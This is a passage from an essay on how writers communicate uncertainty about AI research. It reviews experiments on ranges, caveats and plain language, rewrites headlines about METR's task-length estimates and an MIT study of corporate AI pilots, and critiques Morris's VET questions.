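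Leaving out uncertainty can damage trust when the evidence changes. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* describes a trial in which people read an announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine's effectiveness and later learned that the vaccine was less effective than announced. Their trust in the government's representative generally fell, but it fell less if the announcement had included the uncertainty. *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, reports a similar benefit from stating uncertainty in an experiment with 800 people. This matters for AI because the figures change so often. A newspaper that presented METR's 19% slowdown as a settled fact about AI had more to explain a year later than one that had called it a result for 16 developers using early-2025 tools.

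The hardest objection to answer is that a rough account may still get the direction of change right. In 2025, a person who had heard only that AI was improving very fast was better prepared for the mathematical proofs of 2026 than one who had read a careful article about the 2025 models and their mistakes.

The rule allows for this, because some decisions depend only on the direction of change. A student deciding whether to learn to use AI tools doesn't need an error bar. But a finance ministry can't plan with "AI will raise productivity", since published forecasts of the gain run from less than 0.1 to about 2 percentage points a year. If the careful article about 2025 did not say how quickly the mistakes were disappearing, it also needed more detail.

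### What uncertainty does to trust

Many scientists and journalists leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperature. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate, 1,484,000 people. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third added that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table gives the average ratings across all three topics.

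| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague statement | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference to trust in the number or in its source, but the vague statement lowered both. In the combined data from four experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number slightly, by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the vague statement, but it had no clear effect on trust in the source.

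Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable. A reader who assumed that officials count every unemployed person should rely on the figure a little less after learning that it is an estimate. A writer should worry more about readers losing trust in the people who disclosed the uncertainty, but giving a range did not have that effect.

A smaller finding was that adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so these words are not enough to warn a reader. Halving or doubling the width of the range also made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. Without context, readers may not be able to tell a wide range from a narrow one. An account that gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from under two hours to over twenty, may therefore also need to say plainly that the true figure could be several times higher or lower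 than the estimate.

The team also ran an experiment on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Different readers saw different versions of a story about unemployment, which gave the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, the range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably affect trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist. People who fill in a survey on the BBC's website may be unusually trusting, and their ratings of the statisticians were high to begin with.

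Later studies mostly found the same. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, gave 10,519 people in 12 countries a figure for how many older people with COVID-19 needed hospital care. Again, a vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number more than a range did, and only the vague statement reduced trust in the source. In a second study, ranges did not measurably reduce trust in forecasts of deaths, which is encouraging for anyone who reports forecasts about AI. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 experiments and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, and 23 of the experiments individually showed no effect.

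An average effect of zero on trust could still hide opposite reactions among different readers. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) predicted that people would lose trust when uncertainty accompanied evidence they already agreed with. Van der Bles and colleagues had found no such pattern with attitudes to immigration. If the prediction holds for AI, an enthusiast may resent error bars on a record score, while a sceptic may welcome them.

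These experiments also concern measured or modelled statistics. Much of the uncertainty about AI is disagreement among experts over what will happen. This kind of uncertainty often lowers trust, and giving a range can't resolve the disagreement.

### Do caveats drive readers away?

People may not read an account even if they trust it. In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) tested whether caveats make stories dull. One of their stories reported that extra testosterone reduces empathy. Some people read it without a caveat, some with a general caveat that the scientists wanted more research, and some with a specific caveat, which added that the empathy test had been quite simple and had left out parts of the skill.

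In three experiments, people thought the researchers were more cautious when a story had a caveat, but found the story just as interesting and easy to follow. In a fourth, journalism students in a mock newsroom chose which press releases to publish, and caveats did not affect their choices. These results may not hold for ordinary readers, who are not paid to finish a story, or for working editors, who have limited space.

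The trial of 312 health press releases described earlier was a harder test because it involved real newsrooms. Adams and colleagues also proposed adding a sentence to some of the releases, chosen at random, about whether the study could show cause and effect. Of these releases, 53% got news coverage, compared with 56% of the rest. The result is compatible with no loss of coverage or a modest one.

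When a press release included a caveat, only about 20% of the resulting news stories did. Journalists followed the strength of the main claim more closely. When the release's main claim matched the evidence, 67% of news claims did too, compared with 39% when it did not. These comparisons were not randomized, but they suggest that a limit is more likely to reach the news story as part of the main claim ("succeeds half the time") than in a separate sentence near the end.

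The best evidence that cautious writing reaches fewer readers comes from social media. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) used software to rate the uncertainty of more than two million tweets about research. When a tweet was one standard deviation more uncertain than its user's average, it got about 4% fewer retweets. In an experiment with 292 people, participants were also less willing to share uncertain messages.

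The experiment is weaker evidence about honest caveats than it seems, because readers chose between an exaggeration and a very timid sentence. One original message said that a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of protein. The confident version said that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that the probiotic "significantly enhances" absorption, and the cautious version said that it "might potentially" do so. A message that gave the size of the effect and a range might have done better than either, but the researchers did not test one.

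Stock caveats may be the worst choice. Nieman Reports' *Why Every Science Story Needs The Right Kind of Caveats* warns that phrases such as "a single study showed" can still make a finding seem too certain, because they don't explain what might be wrong with it. A participant in the German focus groups described in *A very first clue on the subject* had the opposite reaction. After reading that more studies were needed, this person took nothing away from the summary and concluded, "I can't rely on that at all". Under the working rule, writers should usually cut "more research is needed", since it applies to nearly every study and doesn't help readers judge the one being described.

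### Jargon and very easy texts

A relevant detail is useless if readers can't understand it. In *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested ways of explaining a trial of whether wearing glasses protects people from COVID-19. Some versions described the quality of the evidence in plain words, some in the standard phrases of medical reviewers, and some not at all.

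Among Americans who saw no margin of error, 37% correctly understood how uncertain the benefit was after reading the plain version, 33% after the technical one and 21% after the one with no description. In Norway the figures were 53%, 42% and 42%, so the technical phrases there were no better than no description. Holst and colleagues had tested drafts on a few people before the trial, but even with their best version, about half the readers or more misunderstood the uncertainty.

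Margins of error helped only a minority. Between 21% and 36% of people shown one chose the correct description of how precise the result was, compared with at most 4% in any group not shown one. Ranges may do little harm to trust partly because many readers don't understand them. A writer who gives a range should therefore also say in plain words what it means for the reader's decision.

Very easy texts can make readers overconfident. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment in which people read arguments about medical questions, either with many technical terms or with familiar words in their place. The questions were equally difficult in both versions, but readers of the easy version agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own judgement and felt less need to ask an expert.

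The effect also occurs with video. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 people animated summaries of studies. Those who saw plain-language versions understood them better, found the studies more credible and felt better able to evaluate them. A video that warned viewers about this bias made no difference.

Someone who understands a study better has some reason to feel more confident, so greater confidence is not always overconfidence. But simple wording also makes a weak or false claim more persuasive. Salzmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which labelling a text as disputed by fact-checkers made readers more sceptical and keener to consult an expert, though the easy text was still more convincing than the difficult one.

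It makes more sense to explain both a result and its limits in plain words than to bring back the jargon, which would leave people understanding less. "Time horizon", for example, can become "the length of task a model finishes half the time", which is simpler and also makes clear that the model fails the other half.

### Two headlines rewritten

Faisal's headline about METR's November update, "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work", overstates what AI can do. A two-sentence version might read:

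> GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has about an even chance of completing a software or research task that METR estimates would take a skilled person a working week. But when METR asked leading models to design new tests of AI, which takes more judgement, none of the designs was good enough to use.

Fortune's headline "MIT report: 95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing" understates it:

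> In a 2025 study of 52 organisations, about ten had tried an AI tool that was built for one job and used models from 2024, and two or three of them reported a marked and lasting gain. General-purpose chatbots did better. About 26 organisations tried one, and about 21 successfully put it to use.

The second version assumes that the chart's percentages refer to the organisations interviewed. It gives counts instead of percentages so that readers can see how small the study was without interpreting a confidence interval. It leaves out NANDA's commercial interest, which doesn't change the figures.

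Only some of these choices have experimental support. The trials support using numbers rather than vague warnings, and plain words rather than technical ones. They did not test whether people judge AI better when they know a model's release date or how long the task would take a person. Including those details is still sensible, because without the date a reader may apply a result from 2024 to a much better model, and without the human comparison "a week's work" has no clear meaning. No one has tested these two rewritten versions on readers.

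They are also too long for headlines and would work better as opening paragraphs. But a headline can include the most important detail without getting longer. "AI finishes week-long software tasks half the time" has eight words, two fewer than the original. "Most firms in study never tried custom AI" also has eight, and reports what the chart shows about 80% of the organisations.

### Three questions to ask of an article

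Readers can also look for missing details themselves by asking Morris's three VET questions: according to the article, is AI good or bad, how well does it work, and how fast are things changing?

Fortune's story about the pilots is a useful test of these questions. On the first, it presents AI as a disappointing investment rather than as harmful. On the second, Morris advises judging effectiveness against a realistic baseline, which here is how often companies' other new software projects fail. Without that rate, the 95% figure means little. On the third, the most serious gap is the age of the models.

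None of the three questions would have uncovered the main error, which was about what the 95% was a percentage of. VET sorts attitudes to AI, and an article with a clear attitude can still get its numbers wrong.

The third question can also have several answers at once. Morris treats technical progress, adoption and social impact as one dimension, and her diagram merges them with effectiveness. An article describing astonishing new proofs and hospitals that barely use AI would land somewhere in the middle of the diagram, even though neither claim is moderate. A reader would do better to ask separately how fast technical progress, adoption and social impact are changing.

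A position in the middle of the diagram can also be wrong. Morris criticises the moderate Normalcy narrative for leaving people unprepared. An article saying that AI was good at mathematics but still far from proving the Riemann hypothesis would have sounded sensible on 19 November 2026 and been wrong by the next day.
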